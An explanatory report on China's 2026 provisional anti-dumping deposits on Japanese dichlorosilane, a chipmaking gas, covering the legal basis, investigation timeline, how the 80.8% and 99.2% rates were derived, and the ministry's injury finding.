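# China's 2026 Anti-Dumping Deposits on Japanese Dichlorosilane, a Chipmaking Gas

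## What China imposed on Japanese dichlorosilane

Dichlorosilane (DCS) is a toxic, flammable gas that supplies silicon for the thin films on computer chips. On 7 September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce ruled provisionally that Japanese companies were dumping DCS in China and that this had injured the Chinese industry that makes it. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. Since 8 September importers of Japanese DCS have had to lodge a deposit with Chinese customs, at a rate of 80.8% or 99.2%. The case began with a petition from one Chinese producer, Tangshan Sunfar Electronic Materials (also spelled Sanfu). The case is still open, and a final ruling may confirm, change or reverse the preliminary one.

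The decision is Announcement No. 37 of 2026. 新华网's *商务部：初步认定原产于日本的二氯二氢硅存在倾销* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, carries the full text. The deposit rates are 80.8% for Denal Silane, an affiliate of the gas supplier Air Liquide Japan, and 99.2% for Shin-Etsu Chemical and all other Japanese companies. The ministry used some of Denal Silane's figures for the 80.8% rate and relied on the petitioner's evidence for the 99.2% rate.

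To calculate the deposit, an importer multiplies the customs value of the shipment by the rate for the company concerned, then by one plus the rate of import value-added tax (VAT), because VAT would also apply to a duty of that size. For a shipment valued at 1,000,000 yuan, assuming VAT at 13%, the deposit on gas from Shin-Etsu is 1,000,000 × 0.992 × 1.13, or 1,120,960 yuan, which is more than the value of the gas. For gas from Denal Silane, it is 913,040 yuan. The importer, not the Japanese exporter, must pay the deposit and may recover some or all of it when the case ends.

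The announcement covers Japanese dichlorosilane (DCS, SiH2Cl2) with a purity above 99%. Other chemicals under the same tariff code, 28539090, fall outside the case. DCS is a colourless gas with a distinctive smell at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Chipmakers use it to form some of the layers in a chip by passing it over silicon wafers in a heated chamber. There it breaks down or reacts with other gases, leaving a solid film of silicon or a silicon compound such as silicon nitride on the wafer. Logic, memory and analogue chips all contain such films.

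### A charge on imports, not an export control

China's curb applies to imports of DCS from Japan. Some headlines, such as ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, gave the impression that China had cut off its own exports of a chip material. The article itself explains that the 'exports' are Japanese DCS entering China. *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty* (Stan, 2026) correctly reports that China used anti-dumping law "rather than export controls".

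The confusion is understandable, because China also imposed export controls on Japan in the same year. An export control is a government's restriction on goods leaving its own territory. On 6 January 2026, the day before it opened the DCS case, the ministry banned exports to Japan of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) for military users, military purposes and any other end use that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. Shenzhen's commerce bureau, 深圳市商务局, reported the two decisions consecutively in one digest. On 24 February the ministry published two lists naming 40 Japanese entities in total. The lawyers 蒋 and 熊 (2026) explain in *中国出口管制快讯* that Chinese exporters may not sell any dual-use item to the 20 entities on the stricter list. Companies abroad may not transfer dual-use items of Chinese origin to those entities either, and shipments already under way had to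 stop.

Unlike the export bans, the measure on DCS applies to goods travelling from Japan to China, and the Chinese importer must lodge the deposit. An importer that does so may bring in as much Japanese DCS as it wants, for any customer, though a charge of this size may still reduce trade sharply by raising the price. The ministry based the export bans on the Export Control Law and national security, and the deposits on the Anti-Dumping Regulations and injury to a domestic industry.

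The charge is still a deposit, not a duty, although the word "duty" appears in Stan's headline. Under the Anti-Dumping Regulations of China's cabinet, the State Council (国务院, 2004), the ministry may order a deposit itself, but a provisional duty needs a decision by the State Council's Tariff Commission. The rate of either may not exceed the dumping margin in the preliminary ruling. The ministry set the deposits at that maximum.

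### Dumping and injury in Chinese law

The State Council's *Anti-Dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2004)* define dumping as the import of a product, in the normal course of trade, at an export price below its normal value. Normal value is usually the price of an identical or closely similar product in the exporter's home market. If there is no usable home price, the ministry may use the price in a suitable third country, or the cost of production plus reasonable expenses and profit.

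The export price is what the buyer in China pays or owes. If that figure is unreliable, for instance because the buyer and seller belong to the same group, the ministry may work back from the price of the first resale to an independent buyer or, in some circumstances, construct a price on a reasonable basis. The dumping margin is the amount by which the export price is below normal value, after adjustments that make the two comparable.

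If a Japanese company sells a kilogram of gas for 150 yuan at home and 90 yuan to China, both prices taken at the factory gate, it is dumping by 60 yuan a kilogram. Freight and insurance of 10 yuan would bring the gas's value on arrival in China to 100 yuan. Customs charges a percentage of the value on arrival, so the ministry expresses the dumping margin as 60 divided by 100, or 60%. For a margin of 99.2% at the same export and arrival prices, the home price would have to be 189.2 yuan, more than twice the export price. A company can be dumping even if it makes a profit on its sales to China, as long as it charges more at home.

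The ministry can impose a charge only if it also finds that the dumping has injured the domestic industry. Under the regulations, injury can be material injury to an established industry, the threat of such injury, or material obstruction to the setting up of an industry. In the DCS case the ministry found material injury. To continue the example, suppose that a Chinese producer needs 110 yuan a kilogram to cover its costs, but its customers will pay no more than 100 yuan, the price of the Japanese gas. The producer loses 10 yuan on every kilogram. The ministry would weigh that loss together with the volume of the imports, their effect on Chinese prices and the general condition of the industry. It would also have to consider whether the loss had another cause, such as weak demand or a badly run plant, because the regulations forbid it to attribute harm from other causes to dumping.

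### From the application to the preliminary ruling

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) described the course of the investigation in a 30-page annex to the announcement. The petitioner applied on 8 December 2025. The ministry told the Japanese embassy in Beijing about the application and opened the investigation on 7 January 2026, taking 30 of the 60 days the regulations allow for deciding whether to open a case.

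The news site ifeng (凤凰网) later reprinted the opening notice in *商务部认定日本二氯二氢硅存在倾销* (2026). Under the notice, the investigation would cover dumping from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025 and injury from 1 January 2022 to 30 June 2025. Companies had 20 days to register. If a company failed to supply what the investigators needed, the ministry could rule on the facts available, meaning information from other sources.

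Four Japanese companies registered: Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Seika, Taiyo Nippon Sanso and Air Liquide Japan. The Japanese embassy, the petitioner and an importer in Shanghai also registered. On 2 February the ministry sent questionnaires in which it asked foreign producers about their sales in China and at home, their costs and their own estimate of any dumping margin. Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Seika and Air Liquide Japan replied, as did Denal Silane, which makes DCS and sells all of it to Air Liquide Japan. The ministry lists no reply from Taiyo Nippon Sanso.

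On 15 and 16 April officials inspected the petitioner to verify the information it had supplied. The annex records no inspection of a Japanese company before the preliminary ruling, although the regulations permit visits abroad unless the foreign government objects. On 7 May Air Liquide Japan asked for a hearing before the ruling. The petitioner argued on 19 May that a hearing was unnecessary, and on 26 May the ministry refused the request. The ministry told Air Liquide Japan that the company could present its views in other ways, and that the ministry would consider requests for a hearing after the preliminary ruling if necessary.

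The ministry had the power to refuse a hearing. The regulations require it to give interested parties an opportunity to present their views and arguments, but they list hearings only as one of the methods it may use. The ministry continued its exchange with the Japanese companies in writing, sending supplementary questionnaires on 8 June to Sumitomo Seika and to Air Liquide Japan and its affiliates. The petitioner filed an update of its own data on 22 June.

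The preliminary ruling came on 7 September, eight months after the case opened. Interested parties had until 17 September to submit written comments.

### Deadlines and the position in December 2026

After the preliminary ruling, the ministry's spokesperson said that the investigation would continue and end in an objective and fair final ruling, according to Xinhua's *China imposes provisional anti-dumping measures on Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026). Before the final ruling, the ministry must disclose to all known interested parties the essential facts it intends to rely on. The Japanese exporters may offer a price undertaking, which is a promise to change their prices or to stop exporting at dumped prices. The ministry can accept such an offer only after a preliminary ruling, so it may now do so and suspend or end the case in return.

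The investigation must end within twelve months of its opening, though the ministry may extend it by up to six months in special circumstances. The deposits may last four months from the day they took effect, or up to nine in special circumstances. These limits come from the 2004 text of the regulations, and the 2026 ruling cites the articles by the same numbers. The announcement gives no end date for the deposits.

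| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | 7 January 2026 | Opening notice |
| Deposits begin | 8 September 2026 | Announcement No. 37 |
| Investigation normally ends | by 7 January 2027 | 12 months from opening |
| Deposits lapse unless extended | about 8 January 2027 | 4 months from start |
| Deposits lapse at the latest | about 8 June 2027 | 9 months from start |
| Investigation ends at the latest | by 7 July 2027 | 18 months from opening |

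On the ordinary timetable, the two periods end almost together, so a final duty could replace the deposits as they lapse. If the ministry used all of its extra six months, the deposits would end about a month before the final deadline. Imports in that month would probably escape any charge, because a final duty normally applies only to goods that arrive after the final ruling, and the main exception covers only goods that arrived while provisional measures were in force.

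The final ruling determines what importers eventually pay. The ministry must end the case, and importers get their deposits back, if it finds no dumping, no injury, no link between the two, or a dumping margin below 2%. If it confirms that dumping caused material injury, the Tariff Commission may, on the ministry's proposal, impose a duty for up to five years, which a later review can extend. The duty may also apply retroactively to the period covered by the deposits; if it doesn't, importers get the deposits back. If it does, importers owe nothing beyond their deposits for that period, even if the final rate is higher. For example, an importer that deposited 80.8% on gas from Denal Silane would owe nothing more if the final rate were 95%. If the final rate were 50%, the regulations provide for a refund or a recalculation of the difference.

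China has refunded deposits before, in a case on ethylene-propylene rubber from the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. The ministry opened the case in August 2004, imposed cash deposits in November 2005, then dropped the case in February 2006 and refunded the money, according to JETRO's *輸出入管理その他－貿易救済措置* (2025), the Japanese trade promotion agency's list of Chinese cases.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a final ruling, an extension or a hearing in the DCS case. In late November, Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, still showed the charge in force, with no revocation date and the investigation in progress. The entry was last updated on 7 September, so it is thin evidence by itself. The lack of an extension so far is also little evidence that none will come, because in the four cases for which JETRO dates an extension,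 it came on the first anniversary of the opening or up to five days before. For example, the ministry opened its case on Australian barley on 19 November 2018 and extended it on 14 November 2019. If the DCS case follows that pattern, importers of Japanese DCS may not learn until the first week of January 2027 whether the investigation will continue.

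## How the ministry calculated the 80.8% and 99.2% rates

The two deposit rates are dumping margins. For each, the ministry took an average normal value and an average export price for the year from July 2024 to June 2025, adjusted both to factory-gate level, and expressed the difference between them as a percentage of the price on arrival in China. In the annex to its announcement, the ministry describes the evidence it used for each company and gives the resulting percentages, but it does not publish the underlying prices.

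The rates differ because the companies supplied different amounts of evidence. Denal Silane and Air Liquide Japan, the affiliate that sells its gas, reported their sales and costs in Japan. The ministry used those figures for normal value but took Denal Silane's export price from the petitioner. Shin-Etsu reported too little for the ministry to calculate normal value from its figures, so its margin is based entirely on the petitioner's evidence.

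| Company | Normal value | Export price | Price on arrival | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denal Silane, with Air Liquide Japan | Their own sales in Japan, except those below cost | Petitioner's evidence | Their own figures | 80.8% |
| Shin-Etsu | Petitioner's evidence | Petitioner's evidence | Petitioner's evidence | 99.2% |
| All other Japanese companies | Petitioner's evidence | Petitioner's evidence | Petitioner's evidence | 99.2% |

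### The petition's price estimate

When the ministry (MOFCOM) opened the case, it published a non-confidential version of the petition on its website. Commenting on the opening, a ministry spokesperson cited the petitioner's evidence that the price of imported Japanese DCS had fallen by 31% between 2022 and 2024. To show dumping, the petitioner had to compare the prices Japanese companies charged in China with those they charged in Japan, because prices in Japan could have fallen just as much.

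The figures for that comparison are second-hand and come from *卖的比中企贵，日本芯片材料为什么还被认定倾销？*, an article by the Chinese technology channel 科工力量 (2026) on why Japanese gas that costs more than the Chinese product can still count as dumped. According to the article, the petitioner relied on a third party's market survey, which put the average price of DCS in Japan in 2024 at 60.67 dollars a kilogram, or about 432 yuan. End customers in China paid 223 yuan a kilogram for Japanese DCS that year. The petitioner deducted sea freight, insurance and other costs to reach an adjusted export price of 30.93 dollars, and estimated the dumping margin at 94.98%.

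The gap between the two dollar prices is 29.74 dollars. Divided by the export price, it would give a margin of 96.15%. To get 94.98%, the petitioner must have divided by a slightly larger number, about 31.31 dollars, which is the price on arrival:

(60.67 − 30.93) ÷ 31.31 = 94.98%

Customs applies the rate to the value on arrival, so a charge of 94.98% on 31.31 dollars comes to 29.74 dollars, exactly the amount of the dumping. A charge of 96.15% would come to about 30.11 dollars, 37 cents a kilogram more than the dumping.

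The petitioner seems to have used the final selling price in China as the price on arrival. The figure of 31.31 dollars equals 223 yuan, the price that end customers in China paid, at the exchange rate that turns 60.67 dollars into 432 yuan. The final price normally also covers the importer's costs and profit, and any repackaging in China. Not deducting these items favoured the Japanese exporters, because it raised the estimated export price and so lowered the margin. If they came to 10% of the selling price, the true price on arrival would be about 28.19 dollars, the export price about 27.81 dollars, and the margin about 117%.

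Its treatment of the Japanese price may instead have overstated the margin. The article gives 60.67 dollars both as the average selling price in Japan and as the normal value, with no deduction for delivery to Japanese customers. If the survey recorded delivered prices, the petitioner should have subtracted the delivery cost before comparing the two markets. Each dollar subtracted would lower the margin by about 3.2 percentage points. But delivery could hardly account for most of a gap of nearly 30 dollars, so the estimate is better evidence of a large price difference than of its exact size.

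### From 94.98% to 99.2%

The ministry relied on the petitioner's evidence for the 99.2% rate, but that rate is 4.2 percentage points higher than the petition's estimate, and the ministry does not explain the increase. The increase most likely comes from a document that the petitioner filed on 22 June 2026 to update its data, but the ministry gives only the document's title and date.

Part of the increase probably comes from a change of period. The petition's estimate covers calendar year 2024, while the ministry examined dumping from July 2024 to June 2025. The ministry's table of prices in China lists Japanese DCS at 223 yuan a kilogram in 2024 and 220 yuan in the first half of 2025. Import volumes in the two halves of the dumping period were almost equal, so the average price for that period would be about 221.5 yuan. Using that price in the petition's calculation, with everything else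 unchanged, raises the margin to about 96.3%, which accounts for a little under a third of the increase.

A Japanese price of about 61.6 dollars instead of 60.67 dollars, a difference of 1.5%, would account for the rest. A new survey figure, a change in exchange rates or a correction to the freight deduction could produce a difference of that size. A 1% rise in the Japanese price adds nearly two points to the margin because that price is almost twice the price on arrival.

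### Shin-Etsu and the other companies at 99.2%

Shin-Etsu answered the ministry's questionnaire but left most of it incomplete. It listed its sales to China without contracts, invoices, shipping documents or proof of payment. It supplied no data on its sales in Japan or on the costs of the gas it exported or sold at home. The ministry concluded that Shin-Etsu had failed to provide the information needed to determine normal value, export price and costs. It therefore based the dumping margin on the facts available, namely the petition and the petitioner's supporting evidence.

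The ministry says it had warned companies of this consequence in the opening notice, in the notice that accompanied the questionnaires and in the questionnaire itself. Shin-Etsu is not known to have explained the gaps publicly. The ministry does not record the company claiming commercial reasons for withholding its costs and customer contracts, though a company may have such reasons even when an investigator promises confidentiality.

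Sumitomo Seika cooperated more fully, answering both the original questionnaire and a supplementary one, but the ministry still declined to calculate a margin for it. The company has no plant for making DCS. It buys the gas from unrelated Japanese producers, divides it into smaller containers, and sells it in Japan and abroad. The ministry therefore decided that it was not a producer of DCS and did not qualify for a separate rate, which leaves it among the "other Japanese companies" at 99.2%. The ministry does not name Sumitomo Seika's suppliers, but they cannot include Denal Silane, which sold all of its DCS to Air Liquide Japan in the period.

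The same rate covers any Japanese company that did not supply the necessary information, including Taiyo Nippon Sanso, which registered but apparently returned no questionnaire. The ministry justifies applying the rate to companies that never came forward by saying that it notified the Japanese embassy, posted the opening notice and the questionnaires on its website, and allowed 20 days for registration. It based their rate on the same evidence from the petitioner that it used for Shin-Etsu.

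### How the ministry reached 80.8% for Denal Silane

The ministry treated Air Liquide Japan and Denal Silane as one company for the calculation because Air Liquide Japan repackages part of Denal Silane's gas and handles the sales. It calculated the 80.8% rate as a single average for all the DCS they sold, without distinguishing between grades or container sizes, because neither company had asked for a comparison by model or reported costs by model.

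To find normal value, the ministry started with Air Liquide Japan's sales to unrelated customers in Japan, excluding gas the company had bought from other suppliers. The remaining sales exceeded 5% of the volume the company exported to China, the usual minimum for using home-market sales as a basis for comparison.

The ministry then checked whether the companies had sold gas in Japan at a loss. It accepted Denal Silane's figures for the costs of making the gas and filling containers, calculated Air Liquide Japan's repackaging costs from its supplementary reply, and added selling, administrative and financing costs. It adjusted some of Air Liquide Japan's financing costs because they were unrelated to its operations. Sales below full cost made up more than 20% of the volume sold in Japan. The ministry excluded those sales and calculated normal value from the rest.

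Excluding below-cost sales raises the dumping margin. Suppose a company sells equal amounts of gas in Japan at 40, 55 and 65 dollars a kilogram, and its full cost is 50 dollars. The average price is 53.33 dollars. The sales at 40 dollars make up a third of the volume, so the ministry leaves them out and the average rises to 60 dollars. With the export and arrival prices from the petition, this raises the margin from about 72% to 93%.

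Chinese law and the Anti-Dumping Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) both permit this exclusion because persistent sales at a loss are not considered part of the normal course of trade. Under the WTO agreement, if loss-making sales pass the 20% threshold, the investigator must also find that they took place over an extended period, normally a year, and at prices too low to recover costs within a reasonable time. The ministry mentions only the 20% test in its account.

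The ministry rejected the companies' figures for the export price. All of their gas for China passed through a related company there, which repackaged it and sold it to Chinese customers. The ministry considered the price Air Liquide Japan charged this affiliate unreliable because the two belong to the same group. It also rejected the affiliate's prices to independent customers. Air Liquide Japan had included those prices in its own reply, but the affiliate had not filed a separate reply, reported what it spent on importing, repackaging and reselling the gas, or supplied documents to support its prices. When the ministry asked why, Air Liquide Japan said the affiliate had not had enough time to complete a reply. The ministry did not accept this as a reasonable excuse and used the petitioner's export price instead.

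The two sides also disagreed about adjustments to the Japanese price. Deductions from normal value lower the margin, so companies benefit from claiming as many as they can. The ministry accepted deductions for delivery to customers and for the cost of giving them credit. It refused one for transport from Denal Silane to Air Liquide Japan, because gas for Japan and gas for China both make that journey. The refusal is reasonable if the export price also includes the cost of the journey. But the petitioner had already subtracted costs incurred inside Japan from its export price. If those included the same journey, the ministry compared a price that included the cost with one that did not. The effect would be small, since the petitioner estimated that all the deductions for freight, insurance and costs in Japan came to about 38 cents a kilogram, or 1.2 percentage points of margin.

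Air Liquide Japan also claimed a deduction for packaging but supplied no evidence for it. The ministry did not adjust either price for packaging. This kept the comparison fairly even, because the Japanese price and the petitioner's Chinese price were both for gas already packed in containers for customers.

The ministry accepted the companies' own figures for the price on arrival, although it had just rejected the group's internal export price. The export price is used to calculate the amount of dumping. That amount is then divided by the price on arrival to get the rate, because customs will charge the rate on that price. If the dumping comes to 25 dollars a kilogram and the importer declares 31 dollars on arrival, the rate is about 81%. If the importer declares 25 dollars, the rate is 100%, but the charge is still 25 dollars.

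Outsiders cannot reproduce the 80.8% rate without the underlying prices. As a rough guide, if the export price and the price on arrival were the same as in the petition, Denal Silane's normal value would be about 56.2 dollars a kilogram, 7% below the average Japanese price in the petitioner's survey.

### How the rates become deposits

Under the announcement's formula, the deposit is the customs value multiplied by the company's rate, plus import VAT on that amount. At 13% VAT, the deposit on gas with a customs value of 1,000,000 yuan breaks down as follows.

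| | Shin-Etsu | Denal Silane |
|---|---|---|
| Customs value × deposit rate | 992,000 yuan | 808,000 yuan |
| VAT at 13% on that amount | 128,960 yuan | 105,040 yuan |
| Deposit | 1,120,960 yuan | 913,040 yuan |

The importer also owes 130,000 yuan in ordinary VAT on the gas itself, before counting any normal tariff. It therefore needs about 2.25 million yuan to buy and import 1 million yuan of gas from Shin-Etsu.

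After the final ruling in an earlier investigation of glycol ethers (a group of solvents) from the United States, the ministry told customs to calculate VAT on the customs value plus the tariff and the anti-dumping duty (MOFCOM, 2022). Importers had lodged deposits from 11 September 2021 to 10 January 2022. The ministry converted these deposits into duty at the final rate and ordered customs to refund any excess, including excess VAT.

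If the ministry follows the same procedure for DCS and sets a final rate of 50%, an importer that deposited 913,040 yuan on gas from Denal Silane would get back 348,040 yuan. Customs would keep 500,000 yuan in duty and 65,000 yuan in VAT on that duty.

The WTO agreement limits a provisional deposit to the estimated dumping margin. Shin-Etsu's importer deposits 112.1% of the customs value, which complies with the limit because the anti-dumping part is 99.2%, equal to the estimated margin, and the rest is security for VAT.

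### Facts available under WTO rules

The ministry's spokesperson said the investigation strictly followed Chinese law and WTO rules, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026). In a notice on another chemical, resorcinol, MOFCOM (2024) summarised Article 21 of China's Anti-Dumping Regulations, which covers missing evidence. The article allows the ministry to rule on the facts it has obtained and the best information available if a company does not report truthfully, fails to supply necessary information within a reasonable time, or otherwise seriously impedes the investigation.

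Article 6.8 of the WTO agreement gives investigators a similar power, and Annex II sets conditions on its use. Investigators must specify what information they need and warn companies of the consequences of withholding it. They should take account of information they can verify and use without undue difficulty, even if it is imperfect, as long as the company has done its best. If they reject evidence, they should tell the company why and give it a chance to explain. When they rely on a secondary source such as the petition, they should take special care and, where practicable, check it against independent sources. Under Annex II, a company that withholds information may still receive a worse result than one that cooperates.

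The ministry had strong grounds for using facts available for Shin-Etsu's normal value. The company did not report its prices in Japan or its costs, so the ministry could not have calculated a normal value from its reply. The ministry had also warned the company in advance.

The case for discarding Shin-Etsu's export prices is weaker. The company did report its sales to China, and an investigator can request missing invoices. The ministry lists supplementary questionnaires to Sumitomo Seika and to Air Liquide Japan and its affiliates, but none to Shin-Etsu. It also does not record telling Shin-Etsu before the ruling that it would reject the export data, though it may have done so in correspondence it did not describe. If it did not, Shin-Etsu could argue that it never had the opportunity to explain itself, which Annex II requires. The ministry could reply that a company that submitted no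 supporting documents and left out half its sales data had not acted to the best of its ability.

The ministry's check on the petition is also difficult to assess. The ministry says it compared the information from the investigation and carried out a preliminary verification, but it does not name the sources it compared or give the results. Denal Silane's reply provides some independent support for the petition. The ministry found a margin of 80.8% using that company's own Japanese prices, so the petitioner had not simply invented a large price gap. This support is limited because the calculation used the petitioner's export price and excluded low-priced sales in Japan. An error in the export price would therefore affect both rates.

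It would have helped if the ministry had disclosed more of its calculation. The WTO agreement requires a public notice of a preliminary ruling to explain fully how the investigator established and compared the two prices, subject to confidentiality. That exception justifies leaving out Denal Silane's prices, which are commercial secrets. But the 99.2% rate comes from the petitioner's estimate of the market, so the ministry could probably have published an updated average price without exposing any Japanese company's data.

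For companies that never registered, the main issue is whether the ministry gave them adequate notice. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against China in a dispute over American electrical steel, because the ministry had applied facts available to exporters it didn't know about without first telling them what information it needed. In the DCS case the ministry stresses that it posted the questionnaires online for anyone to download, which at least partly answers that criticism. Taiyo Nippon Sanso has less reason to complain on this ground, because it registered and the ministry sent questionnaires to every registered party.

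Sumitomo Seika has a better argument, since it supplied what the ministry asked for and still received the rate for companies that did not. The WTO agreement requires investigators, as a rule, to calculate an individual margin for each known "exporter or producer". Sumitomo Seika is a known exporter, but the ministry can argue that the word "or" lets it assign rates to producers alone. A practical reason to do so is that a producer with a high rate could otherwise send its gas through a repackaging company with a low one. The ministry could instead have guarded against this by limiting a rate for Sumitomo Seika to gas from particular suppliers, but it does not discuss that option.

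### Sales through a related importer

Companies in the same group can set almost any price between themselves. A Japanese parent could hide dumping by charging its Chinese affiliate a high price while the affiliate sold the gas to chipmakers at a loss. The Chinese regulations and Article 2.3 of the WTO agreement therefore allow investigators to start from the price charged to the first independent buyer. Under Article 2.4, they should then deduct the costs, taxes and profit that arise between importation and that sale.

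Suppose an affiliate sells a kilogram of DCS to a Chinese chipmaker for 223 yuan. If the affiliate spends 20 yuan on importing, repackaging and selling the gas and earns 10 yuan in profit, the price on arrival is 193 yuan. Subtracting 3 yuan for sea freight and insurance gives an export price of 190 yuan, which the ministry could compare with the price in Japan.

The ministry was entitled to set aside Air Liquide Japan's internal price under this rule. Whether it was also justified in rejecting the affiliate's resale prices depends on whether the affiliate had enough time to document them. WTO rules give exporters at least 30 days to answer a questionnaire after receiving it, and investigators normally assume it arrives a week after being sent. The ministry's exporter questionnaire in a 2024 case on copolymer polyoxymethylene, a plastic, therefore allowed 37 days. In the DCS case, the ministry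 extended the deadline for Air Liquide Japan, and again for the supplementary questionnaire in June. The ministry was still willing to accept information four months after the first questionnaire, so lack of time is a weak excuse.

However, the ministry's substitute, the petitioner's export price, has a similar gap. The ministry rejected the affiliate's data partly because they did not include the costs of importing, repackaging and reselling. The petitioner's price also starts from a selling price in China. The ministry says that the petitioner deducted sea freight, insurance and costs in Japan, but mentions no deduction for the importer's costs or profit in China. The ministry's better reason for rejecting the affiliate's prices is that no documents supported them.

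Leaving out the importer's costs raises the export price and lowers the dumping margin, so this probably helped Denal Silane. The substitution would hurt the company only if its affiliate charged clearly more than the market average. Air Liquide Japan and Shin-Etsu both told the ministry that their gas was high quality and used in advanced chips, which would be consistent with higher prices. The ministry replied that they had given no proof. With a price on arrival of about 31 dollars, each dollar added to the true export price would lower the rate by about 3.2 points. If the affiliate's records justified an export price 5 dollars above the petitioner's, the rate would fall from 80.8% to about 65%.

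Better records could therefore change Denal Silane's rate substantially but are unlikely to eliminate the finding of dumping. On the rough figures above, the margin would disappear only if the true export price were at least about 56 dollars a kilogram, some 80% higher than the petitioner's figure. As of early December 2026, no Japanese company is known to have published a detailed objection to the ministry's calculation or prices that would support such a correction.

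## Whether Japanese imports injured the Chinese producer

The ministry's finding of material injury depends on its claim that Japanese prices held down the petitioner's prices, and the evidence for that is fairly good. But the petitioner was also starting up a plant that could make more DCS than all of China used. The ministry did not separate the losses caused by the idle plant from those caused by the imports.

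### The Chinese market from 2022 to mid-2025

The ministry's annex gives these figures for the market as a whole.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (kg) | 333,260 | 339,890 | 446,000 | 245,000 |
| Imports from Japan (kg) | 265,370 | 236,540 | 292,750 | 145,820 |
| Japanese share of the market | 79.63% | 69.59% | 65.64% | 59.52% |
| Price of Japanese DCS in China (yuan/kg) | 323 | 245 | 223 | 220 |
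| Total Chinese output (kg) | 18,559 | 97,589 | 140,221 | 73,806 |

The trade is small. Customers in China spent about 65 million yuan, or 9 million dollars, on Japanese DCS in 2024, at 223 yuan a kilogram.

When it opened the case, MOFCOM stressed that imports from Japan had risen overall between 2022 and 2024. They rose by 10% while demand rose by 34%, and Japanese suppliers lost market share every year. Chinese output grew more than sevenfold over the same period.

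The petitioner submitted the import volumes and prices, which come from an industry research firm. Customs statistics don't show DCS imports separately, because the tariff code also covers other chemicals. The ministry considered the Japanese exporters' reported volumes incomplete and their prices unreliable. The prices in the table are what end customers paid in China, so they are comparable with the petitioner's selling prices.

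### The petitioner's sales and losses

For the injury finding, the ministry treated the petitioner as the Chinese industry because the company made at least half of all Chinese DCS in every period. It did not consider other Chinese producers' results. To protect the company's business secrets, the ministry published most of its figures as an index, with 2022 set at 100. The half-year figures use the same full-year base, so unchanged capacity appears as 50 for six months.

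| Petitioner (2022 = 100) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 593 | 1,025 | 200 | 443 |
| Sales volume in China | 100 | 355 | 647 | 365 | 442 |
| Selling price | 100 | 95 | 87 | 92.33 | 91.50 |
| Sales revenue | 100 | 339 | 564 | 337 | 404 |
| Stocks at end of period | 100 | 186 | 250 | 131 | 222 |
| Pre-tax loss | 100 | 123 | 126 | 84 | 62 |

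The ministry has not published the petitioner's prices in yuan, only an index of them that starts at 100. At least one widely available report mistook the index for prices. *反倾销措施落地！多家A股公司手握这一化工品产能* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article on the finance portal 东方财富网, gave the petitioner's prices as 100, 95 and 87 yuan a kilogram, which would make Chinese DCS less than half the price of Japanese DCS.

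We can still work out an upper limit on the petitioner's price, because the ministry says it was always lower than the Japanese price. In the first half of 2025, the petitioner's price was 91.5 on the index and below 220 yuan, so it must have been below about 240 yuan in 2022 and below about 210 yuan in 2024.

### How the ministry linked the imports to the losses

The ministry first found that Japanese and Chinese DCS compete. They have the same formula and much the same uses, several chipmakers buy both, and price matters to those buyers. Japanese companies supplied most of the market, so the ministry concluded that their falling price had an important influence on what other suppliers could charge.

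The petitioner supplied sales contracts and records of its negotiations with several customers. According to the ministry, these customers told the petitioner to lower its price, using the Japanese price as a benchmark, or lose the order. The petitioner did so to keep its production line running and win some of the market. Its price fell by 13% over two years. In 2024 it sold about six and a half times as much as in 2022, but its revenue grew more slowly than its sales volume and it was still losing money.

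The ministry also cited growing stocks, a negative return on investment and a plant running far below its planned level. It concluded that the volume and price of Japanese imports had together caused material injury.

An expensive import can pull down the price of a cheaper domestic product, because a chipmaker expects a discount for the risk of using an unfamiliar supplier. Suppose it wants to pay 60 yuan a kilogram less for the newcomer's gas. The newcomer can charge 240 yuan when the Japanese price is 300, but only 180 if the Japanese price falls to 240. The Chinese technology channel 科工力量 calls the Japanese price a "price anchor" in its defence of the ruling.

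### Whether Japanese prices pulled down Chinese prices

The negotiating records are the ministry's best evidence because they directly concern why the petitioner cut its prices. Outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is, because the ministry does not say how many customers made such demands, when they made them or how much of the petitioner's sales those customers accounted for.

The published prices give the argument weaker support. Between 2022 and 2024 the Japanese price fell by 100 yuan a kilogram, while the petitioner's price fell by at most about 31 yuan, so the petitioner did not have to match the Japanese cuts in full. The discount on Chinese gas was at least 83 yuan in 2022 and then narrowed. The Japanese price could still have served as an anchor if chipmakers were also becoming more comfortable with the Chinese product and requiring a smaller discount.

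The petitioner's price in the second half of 2024 is harder to explain. Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures gives a revenue index of 227 and a volume index of 282 for July to December 2024. The average price index was therefore about 80.5, 13% lower than in the first half. It rose by about 14% in the first half of 2025. Japanese DCS cost about 223 yuan throughout 2024 and 220 yuan in early 2025, so the petitioner's price changed most when the Japanese price was almost flat.

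The ministry missed this swing because it compared the first half of 2025 only with the first half of 2024. On that comparison, the petitioner's price fell by 0.9% and the Japanese price by 1.35%, and the ministry described both as continuing to decline. A large discounted order or a change in customers or container sizes might explain the swing, but a change in the Japanese price does not.

Most of the fall in the Japanese price also came before July 2024 to June 2025, the only period for which the ministry found dumping. The price fell by 103 yuan from 2022 to the first half of 2025, and 78 yuan of that fall came between 2022 and 2023. This does not defeat the case, because investigators commonly examine injury over a longer period than dumping, and a price can be dumped without falling. But the Japanese price barely fell during the dumping period, so the ministry needs to explain the harm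 mainly by how low the price was then.

### Whether the losses were getting worse

The ministry described the petitioner's losses as continually worsening before a partial recovery in 2025. In total they did grow, by 26% between 2022 and 2024. But the company sold far more gas in 2024, so its loss per kilogram sold fell by about four fifths:

126 ÷ 647 = 0.195

The petitioner's loss per kilogram in the first half of 2025 was about 86% below its 2022 level. Its total loss over the twelve-month period of proven dumping was 104 on the index, compared with 126 in calendar 2024. The company was still losing money during that period, but less than just before it.

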